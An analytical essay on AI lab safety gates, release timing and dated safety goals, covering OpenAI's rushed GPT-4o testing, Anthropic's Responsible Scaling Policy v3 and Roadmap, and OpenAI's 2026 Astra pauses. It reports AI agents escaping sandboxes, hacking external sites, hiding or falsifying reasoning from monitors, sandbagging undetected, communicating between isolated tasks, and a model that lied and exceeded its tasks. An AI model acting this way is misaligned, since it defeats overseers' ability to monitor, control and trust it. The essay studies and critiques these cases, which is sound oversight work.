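OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the Preparedness Framework. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three unnamed people said some safety staff had felt pressured to rush to meet the date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

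A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. An unnamed member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed".

Critics and OpenAI agree that the safety testing took one week but disagree over whether that was enough. Their agreement on the timing makes this the best documented of the disputes, even though most of the speakers are anonymous. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes the Post, so it is not an independent source. Many employees had expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report any danger that the tests had missed.

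The preparedness team had planned quite well for a short testing period. In April its representative told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. The backup version was an especially good idea because it would have let OpenAI launch a less capable model on schedule after a bad result.

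The team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI had a written exit criterion, the "medium" score, but the leaders who had chosen the release date also made the final decision on whether the gate was passed. OpenAI needed no waiver because it counted a week as full testing. If the exit criteria had required at least 30 days of testing, for example, someone would have had to approve a waiver for the missing 23. OpenAI published the system card on August 8, so outsiders waited almost three months after the launch to see the company's full assessment.

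### Jan Leike's resignation

Leike helped lead Superalignment, an OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Leike's criticism carries more weight than an anonymous source's because he made it under his own name and had led the work he was describing. But his public statement criticized the company's priorities in general, without identifying a launch date that OpenAI should have moved or a testing period that was too short, and his team worked on longer-term problems than the GPT-4o tests. William Saunders, an OpenAI engineer who had left in February, addressed release dates more directly when he described a pattern of "rushed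 and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He left before GPT-4o's tests, so he must have been describing earlier products.

The Post reported that OpenAI had redistributed the Superalignment team's work to other parts of the company. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the team's closure as part of a substantial cut in safety staff over the following year. Both may be true, since a company can reassign a team's work and still lose the people best at it.

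Leike's complaint fits the lack of an independent decider better than the lack of either of the other two conditions. When the same executives divide people and computing power between products and safety, the safety work can fall behind long before any gate, leaving reviewers to argue only about whether to wait. His statement doesn't show whether OpenAI broke an exit criterion or granted a waiver.

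### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had days instead of months for their work before the expected launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. The newspaper said the launch could come within about a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

The eight testers were anonymous, and some worked outside the company, so they may not have known about all the testing. An outside group with three days of access could describe its own contract accurately even if OpenAI's staff had been testing for weeks. Still, OpenAI responded by explaining why testing took less time than before, which comes close to conceding that it did.

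The explanation is worth taking seriously. In the framework it published the same month, OpenAI argued that more frequent releases need tests that can keep up. Automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, and a small update to a model that has already had a long review probably doesn't need another one.

But OpenAI says these automated tests measure only proxies for a dangerous ability. It checks their results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. A shorter testing window may leave time for only the automated tests. The group then has to ask for a delay to get the slower evidence, and only OpenAI's leadership can grant one.

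OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing how often a deep dive changed the conclusion from the automated tests. If deep dives rarely changed it, a few days of testing might be enough for most models. If they changed it one time in five, a lab that skipped them would be accepting considerable risk to save a few weeks. Without these figures, the company's argument is plausible for small updates but weak for the first model to approach a new threshold.

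The gate in this case had no exit criterion for the amount of evidence. As in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could shorten the tests without breaking a rule, so it did not need a waiver. The leadership that wanted the launch again made the decision.

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Both dates were public, so anyone could check the delay. Google told TechCrunch that it had withheld the card because the release was "experimental", and that it had already tested the model for safety.

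If so, the testing may have been adequate, though nobody has reported how long it took. The fault was that Google released the model before publishing the report on its safety. Google and other developers had publicly promised such reports, but Google evidently didn't treat the report as a condition of release. The "experimental" label in effect exempted the model from that promise, and nobody had to approve the exemption or set a date for it to end. It isn't known who at Google chose the release date or whether anybody objected. Under California's SB 53, large developers can no longer publish the report after the release.

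### Disputes in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore California's law. The dispute was over a rule that such a model needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use. OpenAI said the rule was meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

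The wording of OpenAI's framework partly supports both sides. The list of required safeguards has no exception for models without long-range autonomy, but the explanation next to it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Under a strict reading the safeguards were required, while OpenAI's reading fits the reason given for them. The public dispute was about what the framework required, not about a particular launch date or a short testing window. OpenAI's exit criterion was so ambiguous that the company could settle its meaning after it had a model to release. An independent decider could have ruled on the meaning first. If the strict reading was right, openly waiving the safeguards would have been more honest than adopting a convenient reading.

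The events of that summer also raised the question of who could stop a test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a hacking evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, before the attack on Hugging Face. Three days may have been enough to repair a server, but OpenAI was also restarting tests of agents that had just shown they could get around its controls. It evidently had no criterion for restarting that covered the agents' behavior as well as the server's condition. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the board's safety committee knew about the earlier incidents.

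#### What becomes public

People usually hear about a rushed gate when somebody complains, and about a successful hold when the lab chooses to mention it. Kolter's two formal delays became public because Musk sued OpenAI and lawyers questioned Kolter under oath. These delays suggest that press reports make OpenAI's gates look weaker than they are. Other rushed reviews may also have gone unreported because the staff involved were satisfied, afraid of retaliation or bound by confidentiality agreements. Several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter in June 2024 asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn regulators and the public.

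Sworn testimony can also be slanted. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, and Piedmont Exedra reported that she and two other witnesses each suggested the company wasn't properly fulfilling its mission. Kolter was describing the record of a committee he chairs. Both had reasons to emphasize some facts over others, though either would have taken a risk by inventing an event that documents could disprove.

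### Models that may never be ready for release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a different kind of dispute in November. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be safely released. Sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

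These sources far outnumber the three behind the GPT-4o story, but "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. The article doesn't mention any launch date that anyone refused to move or any testing period that was too short. Some employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which is a prediction about a decision the companies hadn't yet made.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and noted that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. The delay is better evidence than the promise because it shows that the company will hold a model for security at an early stage, when doing so is perhaps easier than just before a launch.

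Another three weeks would have resolved most critics' objections in the GPT-4o dispute, but more time may not help with a model that hides its reasoning. If it doesn't, an exit criterion such as "the model does not deceive its monitors" can't be met by any date, and the person responsible for that criterion will be under pressure to accept weaker evidence. These models had apparently not passed a release gate, so the report can't show that either company granted an improper waiver.

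According to Mills, people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would avoid a fight over the release gate, but staff would still be using models that their colleagues considered unsafe. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." At OpenAI, Altman or someone he names would normally decide whether to allow that use. At Anthropic, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide.

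## Giving safety work its own public dates

A lab can also try to protect its safety work by setting dated safety goals, which are safety improvements it publicly says it aims to finish by a named date. The lab aims to meet that date whatever its models can do by then, whereas a safety gate is a promise not to move a model forward until certain conditions hold.

The difference between a condition and a goal matters most when the work runs late. Suppose a lab plans to have a new monitoring system running by January 1 but finishes it on April 1. If the system is a condition for using the next model internally, the lab has to wait three months to use the model. If the system is only a goal, the lab has to explain the delay, but staff can use the model unmonitored in the meantime.

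A dated goal has an advantage earlier in the project, though, because it gives people a reason to start on a safeguard right away. A gate gives them little reason to hurry while the model that would need the safeguard still seems far off, and by the time it seems close, there may be too little time left to get the safeguard ready.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI gave Leike's Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then the company's chief scientist, led the team with him. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

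The team apparently never got that computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing budget never came close to 20 percent. Leike wrote when he resigned that month that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the team after he and Sutskever left, ten months into the four years.

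The promise was too vague to enforce. According to Fortune's sources, it wasn't clear whether the team would get 20 percent every year or a total of 20 percent spread over four years. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled in a year, the full share would have been less than 7 percent of the new total.

The four-year date gave the team little protection. OpenAI had announced no dated milestones before July 2027, so it could leave the team short of chips for ten months without missing a deadline. If the plan had worked, OpenAI would have had an automated alignment researcher by July 2027, eight months before its March 2028 target for a general AI researcher.

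### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic made dated goals a central part of its safety policy on February 24, 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced version 2. The old policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, mainly to stop its models from helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them.

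The first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI noted, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards by default and adopts stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

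Version 3 replaced the promise with regular Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will openly grade its progress. It hopes the goals will push it to do work that it would otherwise put off, that needs several departments to cooperate, and that may conflict with its commercial priorities.

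The change matters most for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3 drops that threshold and keeps only a much higher one, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model reaches the higher threshold, Anthropic's own plan is largely to finish goals from the Roadmap. Protecting the model's weights from state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the whole industry. So for the ability closest to OpenAI's March 2028 target, Anthropic has replaced a safety gate with a list of goals it expects to have met.

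### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He explained his reasons for the change the day version 3 came out.

Karnofsky's first example was Anthropic's success in making its models much more resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Its researchers had given priority to classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy required strong protection. Staff in different departments, who had other priorities, then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run them too. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like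 its policy, but he wasn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky thought the policy had worked here because the target was ambitious but achievable. The results for security were more mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought the company could probably have met without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data could leave its network. The policy led Anthropic to invest more in security, but he worried that it had neglected many small, dull improvements.

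Karnofsky thought the levels above ASL-3 were not achievable. Most people understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time unless the company paused, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. The urgency of the earlier work had disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the threshold was further away than it looked.

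The threat of a pause also discouraged staff from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

He also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and Anthropic might not be able to convince governments that the danger was real. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that its models' help with weapons posed little risk. Nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

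Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic had been using one list of safeguards for too many purposes. It was advice to the industry, a standard for judging risk and the company's own work plan. Version 3 separates these. For the work plan, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was feasible. Karnofsky compared this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

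The pressure on staff doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause. Staff face it because they judge models for the company that would have to stop, and Anthropic could have given that job to someone with no stake in the result. But an independent judge would have been more likely to trigger the pause, and wouldn't have made security against state attackers any easier to achieve. The argument therefore depends mostly on Karnofsky's belief that pausing while other labs continue would be a mistake. Someone who thinks a pause by a leading lab would gain useful time can accept everything he says about pressure and still conclude that Anthropic needed independent reviewers.

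Karnofsky's best example also comes from the old system. Anthropic built its jailbreak defenses while its policy was still to hold back models that lacked them. He thinks this threat mattered less than everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal. If he is right, the Roadmap should work nearly as well without the threat.

### Objections and replies

The reversal made some people doubt any new goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought the company should be held to account for breaking a promise it had benefited from, and should now say it "intends"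 to do things, not that it has "committed" to them.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said that many employees, himself included, had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgment. Habryka and Thomas both acknowledged that Karnofsky had been more cautious about the commitments from the start. Thomas still preferred the new policy and urged critics to examine whether its goals were good.

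Another objection is that Anthropic can change the goals whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that changing the policy had been far from easy, since version 3 took a year from when he first pushed for it in February 2025. He wanted future changes to meet some resistance, but he also wanted people to judge each change on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening was bad. This is a fair answer about the policy, but the Roadmap is much easier to change, and Anthropic moved one of its dates 33 days after setting it.

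Critics also pointed out that missing a goal doesn't stop anything. Mowshowitz thought that public aspirations would make Anthropic more likely to do the work, but would be "weak precommitment devices" if it later decided not to. He argued that people's anger at broken commitments had been what enforced them, and that Karnofsky was treating that anger as another reason not to make commitments. Karnofsky replied that a missed goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in their performance reviews. He added that the old policy hadn't made staff sacrifice everything else for safety either.

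GovAI suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. This would help because a team may miss its date for lack of people, which embarrassment can't fix. But a promise of this kind to the Superalignment team failed. To be useful, the promise would have to state an exact amount, and the lab would have to report regularly what the team had received.

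Anthropic could have kept the old gates and added the Roadmap. Karnofsky thought staff would then have two incompatible plans, one listing what they could achieve and the other listing what would make the risk very low. He was probably right that people can't give both lists top priority. But a lab can tell its staff to work on the achievable list and also use certain items on it as a gate, refusing to use a model internally until staff finish them.

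A company that doesn't expect to pause may also lose the ability to do so. In a second post, Mowshowitz noted that version 3 had no gate before release and feared that Anthropic would no longer prepare for a pause or even consider one. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It delayed pretraining a recent model, which suggests that it will sometimes wait without having promised to. Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost to itself.

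Researchers at GovAI were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also thought the Roadmap made it easier to see whether Anthropic was making progress.

### The Roadmap's record

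Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it may change them as its understanding of the risks improves. The table compares the first public date for each piece of work with what happened, based on Anthropic's change log and its archive of previous goals. As of early December 2026, the log showed no changes after October 19.

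| Goal | First date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| Set a follow-up goal on data retention, or announce that there won't be one | May 11, 2026 | Announced on May 5 that there wouldn't be one |
| Study a highly secure research environment, phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; "broadly achieved", without the physical security |
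| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Published in June |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Finished on time |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | October 1, 2026 | Partly done; retired October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open; added October 19 |
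| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Keep "eyes on everything" in internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Open; added October 19 |
| Improve security across the board | July 1, 2027 | Open; expanded October 19 |

#### Finished early

The clearest success is red-teaming, or attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty program that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and had hundreds of participants. It wanted an internal method that could do at least as well as all of them combined, but was only moderately confident of building one by January 2027.

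The company finished the work almost three months early. It tested an automated system on eight questions from the bounty program, against three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is a strong result, and Anthropic had said beforehand how it would judge success. However, the published comparison covers only biological classifiers, although the original goal also included chemical weapons. Anthropic has promised a more detailed account. The result should also help with short testing windows, because a lab can run a two-day attack in a window far too short for a bounty program.

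#### Moved and narrowed

The secure-environment study began as one of Anthropic's "moonshot" security projects. Staff would simulate, on a very small scale, how the company could work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. In the first phase, they had to list what this would require and do a preliminary analysis of the cost and time.

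On May 5, ten days before the phase was due, Anthropic moved the date to September 30 so the same people could work on its broader security goal, which it thought would reduce risk more. The team now had about six months for a phase planned to take six weeks.

In October, the company reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had made the inventory. It had also done more than the first phase required by building prototype environments and running work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. But it had given other work priority over the physical protection. Its public update didn't include an estimate of the cost or time of a full system.

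Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the delay and announced it before the deadline, so the change seems consistent with its standard. The change is less encouraging about whether the Roadmap helps safety work compete with commercial priorities, as it is meant to, because the staff came from another safety project. Nothing in the public record shows Anthropic moving staff off a product to meet a Roadmap date.

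#### Dropped after a report

Anthropic offers some customers "zero data retention", meaning it doesn't keep records of how they use its models. This protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. In the Roadmap, Anthropic promised to analyze the problem and set new goals based on that analysis, although the details allowed it to announce that it wouldn't set any.

Anthropic finished the analysis three days early and then decided not to set a new goal. It said it was starting a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, and that "other internal processes" would keep the work moving without a public date. That may well be true, but outsiders can't see those processes. They can see that Anthropic wrote the report on time, but they don't know when to expect the improvements it was supposed to lead to.

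#### The retired alignment goal

Under the goal of upholding Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company would keep the public version up to date, check its training data for serious conflicts with the Constitution, and assess its models' alignment using interpretability as well as ordinary tests. It would also "thoroughly" test its own alignment arguments, probably by checking whether its methods could catch models it had deliberately made misaligned.

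The goal was due on October 1, and Anthropic retired it on October 19. Anthropic said it had kept the Constitution current and included evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards, but had tested its alignment arguments "not as extensively" as it had intended. The shortfall seems to have been in work that didn't involve interpretability. In February, Anthropic had been highly confident of that work and only moderately confident of the interpretability work.

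Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later re-run found nothing either. Dropping a check that duplicates others is reasonable, but a check for rare and serious errors will usually find nothing even when it is worth having. Whether Anthropic was right to stop depends on how likely the checks were to catch a bad example, which it could have measured by planting some.

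Anthropic said it was rethinking its alignment goals, which its standard permits because the company's understanding may have changed. But it also admitted to doing less testing than planned, and the standard is meant to keep the company from dropping a goal for that reason. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

The October list therefore no longer has a dated alignment goal. Anthropic still promises to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, and its July policy still includes systematic alignment assessments in its plan for automated research. The Roadmap also lists consistent alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have achieved when such research becomes plausible, which could be as soon as early 2027, but it sets no deadline for them.

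Alignment evidence depends on the finished model, which is an argument for tying alignment work to a gate rather than a date. But the retired goal also included Anthropic's aim of auditing significantly more capable models before their public release. The company can still set dates for the parts of that work that don't need a new model, such as testing its audit methods on deliberately misaligned models.

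#### Still open

The three open goals from February are harder than most of those Anthropic has finished, because they would change daily work across much of the company. For "eyes on everything", Anthropic has to collect records of all its critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models. This would also help with alignment, though mostly by catching bad behavior after it happens.

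An incident this summer showed why the monitoring matters. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. The company noticed only when OpenAI's problems prompted it to review past tests.

The investigation system also has to be ready by January 1. Anthropic wants it to look, with little or no human involvement, for patterns of misuse across many users, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. For the broad security goal, the company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. In October it added the physical security of its data centers and the security of the computing platforms it runs on.

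The July date is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecast that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If they do, the main security improvements may arrive several months after those models. Anthropic expected to have finished "most" of its goals by early 2027, but it didn't list this one among them. It may be impossible to do the work faster. In that case, Anthropic can use the date to estimate how long it might have to hold or restrict such a model, but the Roadmap doesn't require it to do either.

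### Which goals held their dates

Of the eight goals with an outcome, Anthropic met six on time or within about a day. Three of those required only writing a document or announcing a decision, and another required only starting some projects. The other two were technical, but each had a narrow result that a team could build and demonstrate. The study that slipped needed people Anthropic wanted for a larger project. The goal it retired combined several continuing practices and used words like "thoroughly", which are hard to test.

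Dates seem to work best for a single product with a clear test. This is encouraging for test software or a monitoring prototype, which labs can build before a model is ready. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic will meet its January goals, because they cover many teams and have no equally simple test. Eight outcomes in eight months is also a very small sample, and the company chose goals it thought it could achieve, so you would expect a good success rate.

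Finishing on time also does not show that the public date was the reason. Anthropic might have built its red-teaming system just as quickly without announcing it. Better evidence would be a case in which staff wanted to postpone a safety goal to make room for a product launch, but did not because the date was public. Anthropic could publish such cases without revealing much about its security.

### Who does the grading

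GovAI complained that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". For example, Anthropic judged its secure-environment project "broadly achieved" even though the project's physical security was not in place, and nobody outside the company had to agree. A false claim would be risky because the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees can read the full Roadmap, but they have less reason to object to a generous assessment.

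Whether a goal counts as met can depend on who grades it, as with the policy proposals. The goal was a set of ambitious proposals for managing AI risks globally, with requirements that grow stricter as the risks increase. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which covers what governments should do "in the near term" about testing, outside evaluation, incident reports and defenses against biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic judged the goal met. An outside grader might have agreed, or might have objected that the longer-term proposals were missing. Anthropic has since added a goal on the pace of AI development, which covers part of that gap.

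Self-reporting can still be informative. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the Risk Reports, but by August he said he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose. Anthropic also records the postponed study and the unfinished alignment tests in the Roadmap's log. The company seems fairly honest about its failures, at least on work it chose to give public dates.

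METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found different problems in the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with automated AI research. The company's summary of a staff survey about model use counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A well-meaning company can easily miss such problems when it checks its own work. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

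Nobody has published a similar review of the Roadmap. Anthropic's February Risk Report spent no more than a page on Roadmap progress, which is understandable because the goals were only a few days old. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report on the status of its main security, monitoring, alignment and red-teaming work, with review by at least one outside party. Any safeguards still unfinished by then would already be late. An outside reviewer could start much earlier, with the two goals due on January 1.

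## OpenAI's Astra delays and its September 2026 target

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, withheld one model, released several others and said it had met the first of its two dated capability targets. It published dates, reasons and some computing figures for the pauses and the withheld model, which makes this the best-documented case so far of a lab applying safety gates while working toward a dated capability target.

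### From the July pause to the August restart

On July 20, OpenAI established that its AI agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that ran code for its training, then restored it with extra restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring. According to OpenAI, most of the computing power used for Astra's reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 went to testing these improvements.

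OpenAI could have acted earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the pause. But the leaders who responded to the server crash in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating with one another. So when the tests resumed, the people who could stop them didn't know the best reason to do so. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but its announcement didn't name these people.

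The next hold came from the Preparedness Framework. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, roughly the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

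On August 18, OpenAI published new standards for monitoring, alignment and security. Much of the Astra work was still waiting to move into more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving the safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. TechSpot complained that the company had never said when its slowdown began or when it would return to a normal pace. OpenAI later posted that the first restrictions began on July 20 and that the run had restarted on August 28.

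It is harder to tell what evidence ended that hold. On August 18, OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. When it announced the restart, it gave a somewhat different reason, that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It published encouraging alignment results for Astra in the same post, so it may well have had the evidence it was waiting for. But it didn't say how strong that evidence had to be or who judged it.

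Outsiders had examined what went wrong in July. The security company CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their own report on the models' behavior two days before the restart. But OpenAI didn't say that any of them had approved the restart, and it seems to have decided alone whether the next run was safe.

### Releasing Astra

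On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had Critical hacking ability but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical.

The most relevant evidence came from a test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in. Testers gave models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. In separate jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

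A score of zero on the break-in tests doesn't rule out rare attacks, which matter when a lab will run the model an enormous number of times. If OpenAI ran 200 of the tests, a model that attacked its surroundings in 1.5 percent of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. Over 10,000 similar tasks, that model would attack its surroundings about 150 times.

OpenAI also relied on monitoring to catch what the tests had missed, but the monitoring worked less well on Astra than on Sol. Astra's test results were better than Sol's, but OpenAI was less able to check whether they were genuine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, admitted that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. A few days later, Pachocki wrote in a post reported by Kahn that OpenAI's ability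 to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing".

Under the framework, Altman or someone he named had the final decision. In its announcements of September 1 and 3, OpenAI didn't say what its Safety Advisory Group or the nonprofit's safety committee had recommended. On September 6, three days after the release, OpenAI announced that it had met its target of developing an automated research intern.

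### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 25, four weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. A research model had also used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

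This failure casts some doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had restarted the large run because its new requirements were in place, but within weeks a model had found a gap. In August the company apparently had better evidence that it had adopted the requirements than that they worked. However, the access was limited, and configuration errors are ordinary mistakes that good rules won't always prevent.

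OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It was right to set a condition instead of a date, but almost any new safeguard could satisfy this condition. The pause lasted four weeks, until October 23. It seems to have been broader than July's, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company resumed both internal use of its most advanced systems and their reinforcement learning.

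The evidence for this second restart was better. OpenAI moved frontier training into environments with no internet access and had its strongest models try to break out of them. Their findings, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. Finding such holes before a restart is much better than finding them after, but if testing is still turning up problems, there are probably more to find, as with the software testing curves. It would therefore help to know how long the models had gone without finding anything new. OpenAI again decided for itself that the results were good enough.

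Three days into the pause, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests, it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

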